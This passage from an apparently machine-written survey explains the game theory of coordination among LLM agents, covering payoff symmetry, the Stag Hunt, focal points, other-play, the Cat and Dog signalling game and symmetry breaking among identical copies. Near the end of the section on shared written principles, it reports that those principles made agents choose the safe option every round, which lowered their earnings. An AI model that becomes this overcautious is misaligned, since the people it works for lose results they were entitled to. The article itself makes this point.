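# Coordination among AI agents with symmetric and asymmetric payoffs

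## Games, payoffs and what makes them symmetric

Research on coordination among AI agents covers situations in which several agents act in the same environment and the result for each depends on what the others do. Most of this research now deals with LLM agents, which are large language models that choose actions in a task on instructions from a person or another program. These agents write code for the same software, bargain with each other or draw on the same computing capacity, and they may come from one developer or many. Researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices, to analyze when the agents will settle on a joint course of action and whether it will be a good one.

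### Two coding agents as a game

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two coding agents that start from the same price service and work in parallel, neither seeing the other's changes. Agent A adds a cache, a store of recently read prices, and changes the existing update function to delete the cached copy whenever a price changes. Agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each patch works alone, and the two merge without a textual conflict. But the combined program returns a price of 100 after the true price has fallen to 80, because B's function never clears A's cache.

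Either of two conventions would fix this. Under "clear on write", every function that changes a price also deletes the cached copy, so B has to write some extra code. Under "check on read", functions write straight to the database and the cache verifies each entry before returning it, so A has to write the extra code. Suppose the agents choose a convention at the same time, without talking, and a mismatch breaks the merged program. An agent gets 3 points if the merge works and it didn't have to write the extra code, 2 points if the merge works and it did, and 0 if the merge breaks. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

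| | B: clear on write | B: check on read |
|---|---|---|
| A: clear on write | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A: check on read | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a game by its players, the actions open to each, and a function that gives every player a payoff for every combination of actions. The players here are the two agents. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent, given the goal set by its instructions or training. A strategy is how an agent chooses its action. An agent with a pure strategy picks one action, while an agent with a mixed strategy picks at random with fixed probabilities.

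A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both matching cells qualify. When both agents clear on write, switching alone would take A from 3 points to 0, or B from 2 to 0. When both check on read, it would take A from 2 to 0, or B from 3 to 0. The game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium. If A chooses "clear on write" with probability p, B will randomise only if its two options earn the same on average, so 2p = 3(1 − p) and p = 3/5. The same reasoning for A gives 3q = 2(1 − q), so B chooses "clear on write" with probability q = 2/5. The agents then match with probability 12/25, and each earns 1.2 points on average, less than the 2 points the less favoured agent earns in either pure equilibrium.

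An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Both matching cells are efficient, unlike the mixed equilibrium. The joint payoff, the sum of all agents' payoffs, is 5 in either matching cell and 2.4 in the mixed equilibrium. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same figures to illustrate their benchmark in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. In their example, two language models that cannot communicate both pick the first option and earn 3 and 2, each more than the 1.2 they would average by randomising independently.

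### Common payoffs, symmetric games and equal shares

Whether this lopsided-looking table describes an asymmetric game depends on what "symmetric" means. It can mean that the agents always receive equal payoffs, that they could trade places without changing their prospects, or that a particular equilibrium gives them equal payoffs.

In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same payoff in every outcome. *CooperBench*, a test of paired coding agents by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), works this way. Each agent builds a different feature, but the scorer merges the two patches and runs both sets of tests on the result, so the pair succeeds or fails together. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) points out that the best outcome of such a game is always a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that gained by changing its strategy would raise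 everyone's payoff above the maximum, which is impossible. Coordination can still be difficult when agents have no conflict of interest. In *CooperBench*, pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models, completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

A game is symmetric if swapping the players leaves the payoffs of every strategy unchanged. With two players, this means that A earns the same from playing x against y as B does. The agents may still earn very different amounts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) use in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 10 and the cooperator earns 0, whichever agent defects. Conversely, a common-payoff game, in which all agents earn the same amount in every outcome, need not be symmetric.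 If both agents earn 5 when A does the hard job and B the easy one, but only 1 when they swap jobs, their interests coincide completely but the game is asymmetric. Researchers have confused the two ideas. *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (Ham, 2013) shows that a definition of symmetry published by Dasgupta and Maskin in 1986 also requires all players' payoffs to be identical when there are three or more players.

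Whether the players get equal payoffs, by contrast, depends on the outcome, even in a symmetric game. Tewolde and colleagues give a symmetric version of Chicken in which two yielding players get 0 each, a player that holds firm against a yielding one gets 1 while the other gets −1, and two firm players get −10 each. In both pure equilibria, one player gets 1 and the other −1. In the only equilibrium with equal payoffs, each player yields with probability 0.9 and expects −0.1, for a joint payoff of −0.2, compared with 0 in the pure equilibria.

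The coding game is an instance of Battle of the Sexes, the standard model of two players who want to match but disagree about where. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) presents it as an example of an asymmetric game, and with the original labels that is right: "clear on write" against itself pays A 3 and B 2. But the names of the conventions are incidental. Call each agent's preferred convention "my favourite" and the other one "yours", and the table becomes:

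| | B: my favourite | B: yours |
|---|---|---|
| A: my favourite | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A: yours | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Now either player earns 3 for playing "my favourite" against "yours" and 2 for playing "yours" against "my favourite". The game is therefore symmetric, although each pure equilibrium still gives the players unequal payoffs. *Structural Relations of Symmetry among Players in Strategic Games* (2017) likewise notes that Battle of the Sexes counts as symmetrical once differently named actions are treated as equivalent. Whether such a game is symmetric depends on the definition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition (1944) requires the players to share one set of labels, while Nash's (1951) allows relabelling. Nash's fits better with what Ham calls fairness, the players' indifference about which position they occupy. In the coding game, an agent would have no reason to prefer A's position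 to B's, or B's to A's.

The new labels also change the problem from choosing the same thing to choosing different things. Two copies of one model that reason identically from these labels will pick the same one, and the merge will break whichever one they pick.

### When unequal numbers change nothing

Suppose B's scorer switches to units a tenth as large, so that B earns 20 or 30 points instead of 2 or 3. The matching cells are now (3, 20) and (2, 30). B's incentives stay the same. Matching still beats a mismatch, and the condition for the mixed equilibrium, 20p = 30(1 − p), still gives p = 3/5. But the joint payoff, which was 5 in both matching cells, is now 23 under "clear on write" and 32 under "check on read". A planner who maximised the sum would now always choose B's favourite, only because the units changed. Joint payoffs are therefore meaningful only when the agents' units can be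 compared.

Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding an amount that depends only on the other players' actions preserves a game's Nash equilibria. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, showed that among transformations that recompute each payoff separately, no others do so for every game. The additions can, however, change which equilibrium a player prefers. If A gets a bonus of 5 whenever B checks on read, A still does best by matching B, so the equilibria don't change. But A now earns 7 in the equilibrium it used to like less and 3 in the other, so both agents prefer the same one. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes more generally that strategically equivalent games have the same equilibria but not necessarily the same payoffs at those equilibria.

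LLM agents do not always behave as the theorem implies. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in their Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10 and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten rounds at each scale. Cooperation varied with the scale, although the best responses stayed the same. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason to treat payoff scale as part of an experiment's design.

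### Where asymmetry comes from

Differences between agents matter when they change an agent's incentives or its share of the result. The most obvious are differences in the resources an action uses. If "check on read" takes A extra computing time worth 2.5 points, A earns −0.5 where it previously earned 2, and "clear on write" is better for A whatever B does. This removes one pure equilibrium and the coordination problem. Goals differ when the agents act for different owners, such as one who wants speed and one who wants accuracy. Abilities differ when the agents run on different models, and one agent's weakness can affect the other's payoff. If B writes the extra code correctly only half the time, "clear on write" is worth 1.5 to A and 1 to B.

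Agents can have unequal information without any change to the payoff table. An agent that sees its partner's finished patch has strategies its partner lacks, because it can adapt to that patch. Xia and colleagues measured the value of this information on tasks built around 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework. An agent running GPT-5.5 that could not see the concurrent change produced a clash in 97% of runs, and a short, accurate message about the change recovered 82%. They designed these tasks to produce clashes, and found only one in 834 runs on pairs of real Django changes that had already passed human review, so we can infer little about everyday work from these percentages.

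Role labels, such as "agent 1" and "agent 2", do not change the payoffs, but otherwise identical agents can base different choices on them.

### Written payoffs and pursued payoffs

An economist studying firms can often assume that each wants profit, but an AI agent's payoff can come from several sources. The instructions may state it, as when Sinishaw and colleagues show each model the payoff table and tell it to maximise its own reward. The task's scoring may determine it, as in *CooperBench*, where the agents never see the tests that decide the result. Earlier training, with its own rewards, has also shaped the model and may have left it with a preference for compromise or helpfulness that isn't in any payoff table.

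Giving agents roles can lead them to act against their payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the payoffs favoured pollution. With role descriptions in the prompt, the agents almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they saw the full payoff table. The two Qwen models reached it in 65 to 90% of runs, but only when the prompt omitted the role descriptions and showed the payoffs. The other two models did not reach it often in any condition. All four models were small (7 to 32 billion parameters) and played single rounds, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models.

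Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, work backwards from play to the payoff that an agent seems to pursue. Leaving aside a term for the environment, their formula is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y|,

where X is the agent's own payoff, Y the partner's, m the weight on material results, a the share of that weight given to the partner, and e the dislike of inequality. In the coding game, an agent with a = 1/2 and e = 0 values both matching cells at 2.5m. If both agents are like that, the conflict vanishes and they face a common-payoff game. Multiply B's points by ten and the values become 11.5m and 16m, so that both now favour "check on read". Rescaling is harmless only for agents that ignore each other's payoffs.

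Their experiments covered Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in three games about shared goods, risks and resources. The inferred weights broadly followed the priorities in the agents' instructions but varied with the model and the game. Preferences that the models revealed in isolated choice tasks did not consistently predict how they played. The inference is limited because a low contribution to a common pot may reflect either indifference to others or short-sighted planning, and the method estimates both together. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) fits a similar formula and reports that agents in identical positions gradually move towards maximising the total payoff, whereas strongly unequal agents do not reach that outcome. An agent that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore value the outcomes differently from the stated payoffs, so that for it the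 game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The standard games

Six two-player games recur in the research. All are symmetric when suitably labelled, so one player's payoffs are enough to specify each game. The Stag Hunt payoffs come from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), where two agents choose between making a query and working locally. The payoffs for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same as those given earlier.

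| Game (first action / second action) | Both first | Own first, other second | Own second, other first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination (left / right) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt (query / local) | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Anti-coordination (left / right) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes (my favourite / yours) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Chicken (yield / hold firm) | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 |
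| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 6 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

- In pure coordination only matching counts, as when two drivers on a narrow road must swerve to the same side. Neither player cares which option they share, so the difficulty lies entirely in guessing what the other will pick.
- In the Stag Hunt a joint effort pays best, but a player that attempts it alone does worst. The better equilibrium competes with a safer one, which game theorists call risk-dominant when a wrong guess about the partner costs less there.
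- Anti-coordination rewards different choices, as when two robots should search different rooms. Its two pure equilibria are equally good, but identical agents have no obvious way to decide who goes where.
- In Battle of the Sexes both players want to match, and each prefers a different match. Either pure equilibrium leaves one of them with the smaller share, though a shared coin toss, the simplest form of correlated equilibrium, can even this out on average.
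- In Chicken each player would like to hold firm while the other yields, and mutual firmness is the worst outcome for both. The pure equilibria require different actions, as in anti-coordination, but here both players want the same role.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma defection pays more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, and the only game of the six whose single equilibrium is inefficient.

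## Matching a partner when interests agree

Agents that all prefer the same outcome can still miss it, because each has to act on a guess about what the others will do. The standard model of this problem is the Stag Hunt. Each hunter chooses stag or hare without seeing the others' choices. Stag pays every hunter 4 if they all hunt it, but otherwise pays nothing to those who tried. Hare always pays 3. For two hunters, the payoffs are:

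| | B: stag | B: hare |
|---|---|---|
| A: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two pure equilibria, (stag, stag) and (hare, hare). A hunter that switched alone would fall from 4 to 3 in the first and from 3 to 0 in the second. Both hunters prefer the first equilibrium, and both know it. But A should hunt stag only if it expects B to do so, and B's choice depends on what it expects of A. A hunter that doubts its partner will hunt stag does better with hare.

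### How much confidence the better outcome takes

If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability p, stag is worth 4p to A on average and hare is worth 3. A should therefore hunt stag only if p is at least 75%.

Larger groups need more confidence in each member, because a single defector ruins the hunt. If three partners each hunt stag with independent probability p, the chance that all of them do is p³, which reaches 75% only when p is about 91%. With nine partners, p has to be about 97%. Three partners who are each 75% reliable will all hunt stag only 42% of the time, which gives stag an expected payoff of 1.7. But if all three run on the same model and always choose alike, 75% confidence in that shared choice is again enough. Messages before the hunt can also raise confidence if the hunters have reason to believe them.

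Game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) named the two considerations that favor different equilibria here. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player prefers it to all the others, as both hunters prefer (stag, stag). In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating. Each hunter would lose 1 by leaving (stag, stag), for a product of 1, and 3 by leaving (hare, hare), for a product of 9, so (hare, hare) is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, hare earns 3 on average and stag earns 2.

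The two criteria can agree. If hare yielded only 1, (stag, stag) would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and a hunter would need only 25% confidence that the other would hunt stag. The criteria conflict when hare yields more than 2. The conflict is severe with the Stag Hunt payoffs from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, where an agent should make the query only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will too. Harsanyi and Selten thought rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and gave priority to risk dominance.

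There is little direct evidence on which equilibrium LLM agents choose. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most repeated for ten rounds. The models' coordination rates all fell between 0.62 and 0.85. But these rates pool results from two versions of the Stag Hunt, two of Battle of the Sexes, a focal-point game, and matching pennies, in which one player wins by not matching the other, so they don't measure how often the models chose stag.

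### Focal points

Dominance doesn't help agents choose between equally good equilibria. Suppose two agents each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. All 100 possible matches earn the same prize. Agents that choose at random match 1% of the time, but people do better. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people look for a focal point, an option that stands out and that they expect others to notice too. In his best-known example, you have lost a friend in New York City and must decide where to go to meet them. In the number game, people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

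Matching on 50 has the same payoff as matching on 37, so any reason to prefer 50 comes from the labels and from what the players know about each other. An option can stand out because it is the only one with some feature, the only one without it, the middle one, or the largest or smallest. These cues can point to different answers (1 and 100 are both extreme, while 50 is central), so the players also have to favour the same cue.

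In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models share such cues with each other and with people. They gave more than 20 models the questions that an earlier study had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, each with a short list of options. Under the "pick" instruction, respondents simply chose an option. Under "guess", they predicted a partner's choice, and under "coordinate", both partners scored only if their choices matched. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

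The score is the probability that two randomly drawn answers agree, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and full agreement on a question with five options scores 5. If eight of ten respondents choose one option and the other two choose another, two of them drawn at random agree with probability 58/90, for a score of 3.2. The average scores were:

| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
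|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from one family tend to give the same answers even when nobody needs to match, which explains their lead under "pick". That lead is therefore not evidence of skill at coordination. When the task changed to "coordinate", people in Nottingham raised their score by 0.98, compared with 0.29 for the Llama models and 0.15 for the Qwen models. The Llama and Qwen figures each pool answers within a single family. A more relevant comparison for agents from different developers covers seven models from three families, and there people clearly outperformed the models on the Nottingham questions.

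Two of the Nottingham questions show where the models went wrong. One asked players to match on one of five times of the week. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the researchers told each model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham, the models almost always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74. The other question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. Telling the models about Nottingham didn't help, but telling them to choose the option most unlike the others raised their score to 2.86, almost equal to the people's 2.88. With that instruction, the models chose Ontario, the only Canadian option, so they would often match each other but not a human partner.

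More reasoning did not improve matching. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, even though the options were in random order and a partner might see a different order.

The researchers also used a bargaining game in which interests partly conflict. Two players assign disks on a board without talking. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of the value. GPT-oss-120B played much like a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player, which suggests that distance served as a focal point. It earned 28.5 on average when matched with the recorded choices of students, who earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also earned 28.5, but the students matched with it earned only 18.8.

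In a final test, models predicted where 65 missing hikers had been found. Prompting the models to look for salient places reduced the average error by 170 metres in the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 classed as focal, but by only 11 metres across all 65. GPT-5.5 saw the true locations when it chose those cases, so a rescuer, who would not have those locations, could not know in advance when to use the prompt.

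### Partners that have never met

Focal points require some shared background. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, have studied what agents should do without any. In zero-shot coordination, separately trained agents first meet in the test and cannot talk or adapt beforehand. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask what general training rule the agents' designers should agree on. The designers can't agree on a strategy for each game because they don't know which games their agents will face.

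In one coordination game, two agents each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9. The levers have no shared names or positions, so the nine better ones are indistinguishable. If both agents choose among those nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9 every time. The 0.9 lever is therefore the best choice unless the agents share a convention for picking one of the others. Without such a convention, it would still be the best choice at any reward above 0.11.

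The usual way to train such agents is self-play, which pairs an agent with a copy of itself. In self-play, two agents can settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1.0, and nothing in training reveals that the choice was arbitrary. The weakness appears in cross-play, which pairs agents made independently. Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, trains an agent to maximise

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

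where J is the expected joint reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rewards unchanged. In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine equal levers. If both agents learn to pull "lever 4", the shuffle sends one of them to any of the nine with equal probability, and the pair earns 0.11. The odd lever has no equivalent, so it stays where it is and still earns 0.9.

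In the experiment, agents trained by other-play earned 0.9 both in training and with agents from other training runs. Agents trained by self-play earned 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. It raised scores with independently trained partners and, in a preliminary test, with people.

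They argued that, in a game without labels, two designers who adopt the same rule can do no better than with this one, and neither gains by switching alone. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues called that proof informal in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), and restated the problem as finding the best algorithm to recommend to players in a random game without labels.

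Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is hard to compute for large games. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided needing this list by training a series of agents together, each learning to respond to the one before it. They reported competitive results in Hanabi, including when their agents played with a bot built to play like a person.

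### The Cat and Dog game

LLM agents face a different version of the problem because they learn about a game from a written description, which reintroduces labels that could serve as focal points. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied whether this helps. They explained cross-play to each agent and told it to aim for a high cross-play score.

In the central task, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to work out which from the other side of a wall. Alice moves first, and both receive the same reward.

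| Player | Action | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turn Bob's light on, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |

If Alice and Bob had agreed that a lit bulb means "cat", they would earn 10 every time. The opposite agreement would work equally well. Without either, Bob learns nothing from the light, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he should decline for 0.5. Removing the wall costs 5 but lets Bob guess correctly for 10, which leaves a guaranteed 5. If Alice signals anyway and Bob interprets her correctly with probability p, they earn an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 75%. Two hunters need the same confidence in the Stag Hunt, and strangers with two equally good codes have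 no basis for it. Other-play would also lead to removing the wall, because swapping the meanings of "on" and "off" leaves the rewards unchanged.

Agents from different developers mostly signalled, and their average scores fell well below 5. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used a lit bulb for "cat", even though it noted in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took a lit bulb to mean "dog". Both called their own reading natural. In repeated trials, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so their signals carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall when playing Alice and, when playing Bob, declined to guess if they saw only a signal.

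The researchers also had five models write programs that play both roles. When one program played both Alice and Bob, it earned 9.75 on average. Two programs written separately by the same model earned 2.41, and programs from different models earned −0.51. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.17 when one of its programs played both roles and −7.50 when two did, so its programs usually used different codes. Many programs matched the words in alphabetical order but wrongly put "on" before "off", so they paired "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they paired "cat" with "off". A description in German could also reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

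Hayler and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 on nine tasks. Both models had high failure rates in seven of them, with GPT-5.2 failing in 9 to 22% of games and Grok in 4 to 53%. The researchers counted a game as a failure if its reward was at or below a fixed threshold, which was 0 for Cat and Dog. They considered the tasks simple enough that failures should almost never happen. These results come from self-play, in which each model played with copies of itself. When the agents chose each move as they played, the researchers tested different models together on only a few tasks because of cost.

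### When labels help

Shared labels can help agents outperform other-play. One small card game had two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8. Programs from different models independently matched the letters of the actions to the numbers on the cards in order, and averaged 9.53. Traditional zero-shot methods ignore such labels and would take the 8. Agents that chose their moves during play also matched human scores in a hinting game, where one player shows a card to indicate which of the other's cards is the target.

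But labels can also create a coordination problem that the payoffs alone would not. One task offers a lever worth 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another lever marked with a big red arrow. Either would work as a focal point if all the agents used it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs.

### Copies and newer models

Most models did worse in Cat and Dog when Hayler and colleagues told them that the other player was an identical instance of the same model. Signaling to a copy can earn the pair 10 if the model always finds the same code natural, because the copy will too. The models behaved as if they had such a code, but they did not. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of the animal. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall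 in over 95% of cases when they saw a dog, and now did so in about half. As Bob, they also guessed more and declined less.

Newer models do not reliably do better. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
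| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal and Grok 4.5 somewhat. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, even at its highest reasoning setting. The smaller GPT-5 mini's average reward fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. The researchers found that longer reasoning made small models more likely to imagine a shared code and to assume their partner would use it.

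### Shared written principles

Designers who can agree on a training rule can also agree on a piece of text. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and added it to every agent's prompt. Under this definition, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To check for one, the agent considers whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the one it is using and whether the players' roles could be swapped. This is close to a verbal version of other-play, except that the agent has to find the symmetries itself.

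In Cat and Dog, the text worked almost perfectly for agents that choose each move during play. All sixteen pairings of four models from different developers earned exactly 5 in every game. Without the text, the same pairings averaged about 3.3, or about 4.3 when given worked examples from other games. These two averages are rough because each pairing played only five games. With the text, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in self-play on six of the nine tasks, and GPT-5.2 on five. Programs benefited less, and mainly in Cat and Dog and the red-arrow task. Neither the original text nor a later version raised scores in a small version of Hanabi.

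The researchers produced that later version by having a model propose revisions and keeping those that scored well on two of the tasks. It is about a third as long as the original and tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might plausibly have. It worked better than the original for Grok 4.1 Fast in self-play and brought modest gains when different models played together.

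The principles can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game related to Cat and Dog, players can develop a code over the rounds, and making the safe choice every round earns 50 in total. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both models made the safe choice every time and earned 50. Hayler and colleagues consider this a better failure than a reckless guess. That is reasonable when a single failure would do serious harm, but GPT-5.2 failed in only 16% of these games without the principles, and an owner who cared about the average result would have done better without them.

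## Taking different roles when agents are identical

Thinking alike helps two agents when they need to match, but hurts when they need to do different things. Suppose an operator starts two copies of one agent to review two files, and each copy has to pick a file without contacting the other. If the copies are deterministic and read the same prompt, they will pick the same file, and the other file will go unread. More careful reasoning won't help, because it will lead both copies to the same answer. Symmetry breaking is the process by which identical agents come to take different actions or roles. It requires something that differs between the agents, such as a random draw, a name or a past action.

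### Choosing at random

If each copy independently picks the first file with probability p, they pick different files with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, so random choice covers both files at most half the time.

The odds of covering every task get worse as the number of copies and tasks grows. Suppose n copies face n tasks, and each copy independently picks one task using the same probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. There are n! ways to give each copy a different task, and each occurs with probability p₁p₂…pₙ. That product is largest when every probability is 1/n, so the best chance of covering all the tasks is n!/nⁿ. This is 50% for two copies, 22% for three, 9% for four and 4% for five.

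Agents are less likely to choose the same task when there are more tasks than agents. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) show that when N agents choose among K options, the probability that they all choose different options is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K). Two agents with eight options, for example, choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. This limit applies to every model, prompt and sampling temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), as long as the agents choose independently from the same distribution.

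### A stable outcome that could be better

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* illustrates the problem with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. Each taxi gets 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one, so if each tosses a coin to choose a group, each earns 1.5 on average. No other strategy does better when both taxis use it. Tossing coins is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one taxi tosses a coin, the other averages 1.5 whatever it does.

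The paper proves that this holds for all common-payoff games. If interchangeable agents share a strategy and cannot raise the payoff by all making the same small change to it, then no agent can raise the payoff by changing its own strategy alone, however large the change. Suppose instead that one agent could raise the payoff by switching to some action. If every agent switches to that action with a tiny probability ε, the chance that exactly one agent's choice changes is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to ε². If ε is small enough, the expected gain from a single switch outweighs any expected loss from several. The small shared change would therefore raise the payoff, which contradicts the assumption.

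Developers often train a team of agents with one set of parameters for all of them. If training reaches an optimum for these shared parameters, the owner of one agent has no reason to modify it alone. But developers also can't improve the team by retraining one agent at a time.

The theorem does not guarantee an efficient outcome, as the taxis' 1.5 shows, and several agents may still gain by changing their strategies in different ways. If Auto drives home 60% of the time and Mobile drives to work 60% of the time, they serve different groups 52% of the time and earn 1.52. Once either taxi favours one group, its partner earns more by favouring the other, so even a small disturbance can pull them away from even odds. Apart from some degenerate games, every shared optimum that involves randomising is unstable in this sense. In tests on common-payoff games with random payoffs and two to five players,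 the best shared strategy found involved randomising in 36 to 60% of the games.

Identical agents sometimes do better by not trying to take different roles. In another of the paper's examples, ten robots each earn 1 if they all choose action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If each robot picks *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, exactly one picks *b* only 39% of the time, so the robots do much better on average if they all choose *a*.

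### Trying again, labels and shared signals

Private randomness works much better when agents can see the result and try again. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (Zhang, Combes and Yang, 2026) describes a rule called musical chairs, in which each agent picks at random until no other agent has made the same choice, then keeps that choice. Two agents with two tasks have a 50% chance of separating in each round, so they need two rounds on average, and fewer than one pair in a thousand will still be clashing after ten. Three agents with three tasks need 2.6 rounds on average if they can see which tasks are still free, compared with 4.5 if all three start again after any clash.

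People do something similar when they meet on a pavement and keep stepping to the same side, which *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) calls the "pavement tango". Their histories are identical until they first choose differently, and after that they can use the difference to decide what to do next. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) analyses repeated games between players with identical preferences and shows how they can use precedents as focal points to reach and maintain coordination. The two file reviewers would pick at random until they chose different roles, which would take two rounds on average, and then keep those roles.

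An operator can avoid the delay by numbering the copies and telling copy 1 to take the first file and copy 2 the second. This gives each copy a label and a rule that maps labels to tasks. With only the labels, the copies would have to arrive at the same rule on their own. Populations of agents can also learn to base their behaviour on roles.

A shared random signal doesn't separate identical agents, because they all see the same value and respond to it in the same way. If the agents also have labels, the signal can select a random assignment of labels to tasks, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This gives every agent a different task without always giving the worst one to the same agent. If the agents can communicate, they can make their own labels. Each draws a long random number and announces it, and the order of the numbers determines the roles. Two agents drawing 20-bit numbers would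 get the same one about once in a million attempts.

### Matching and differing in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*

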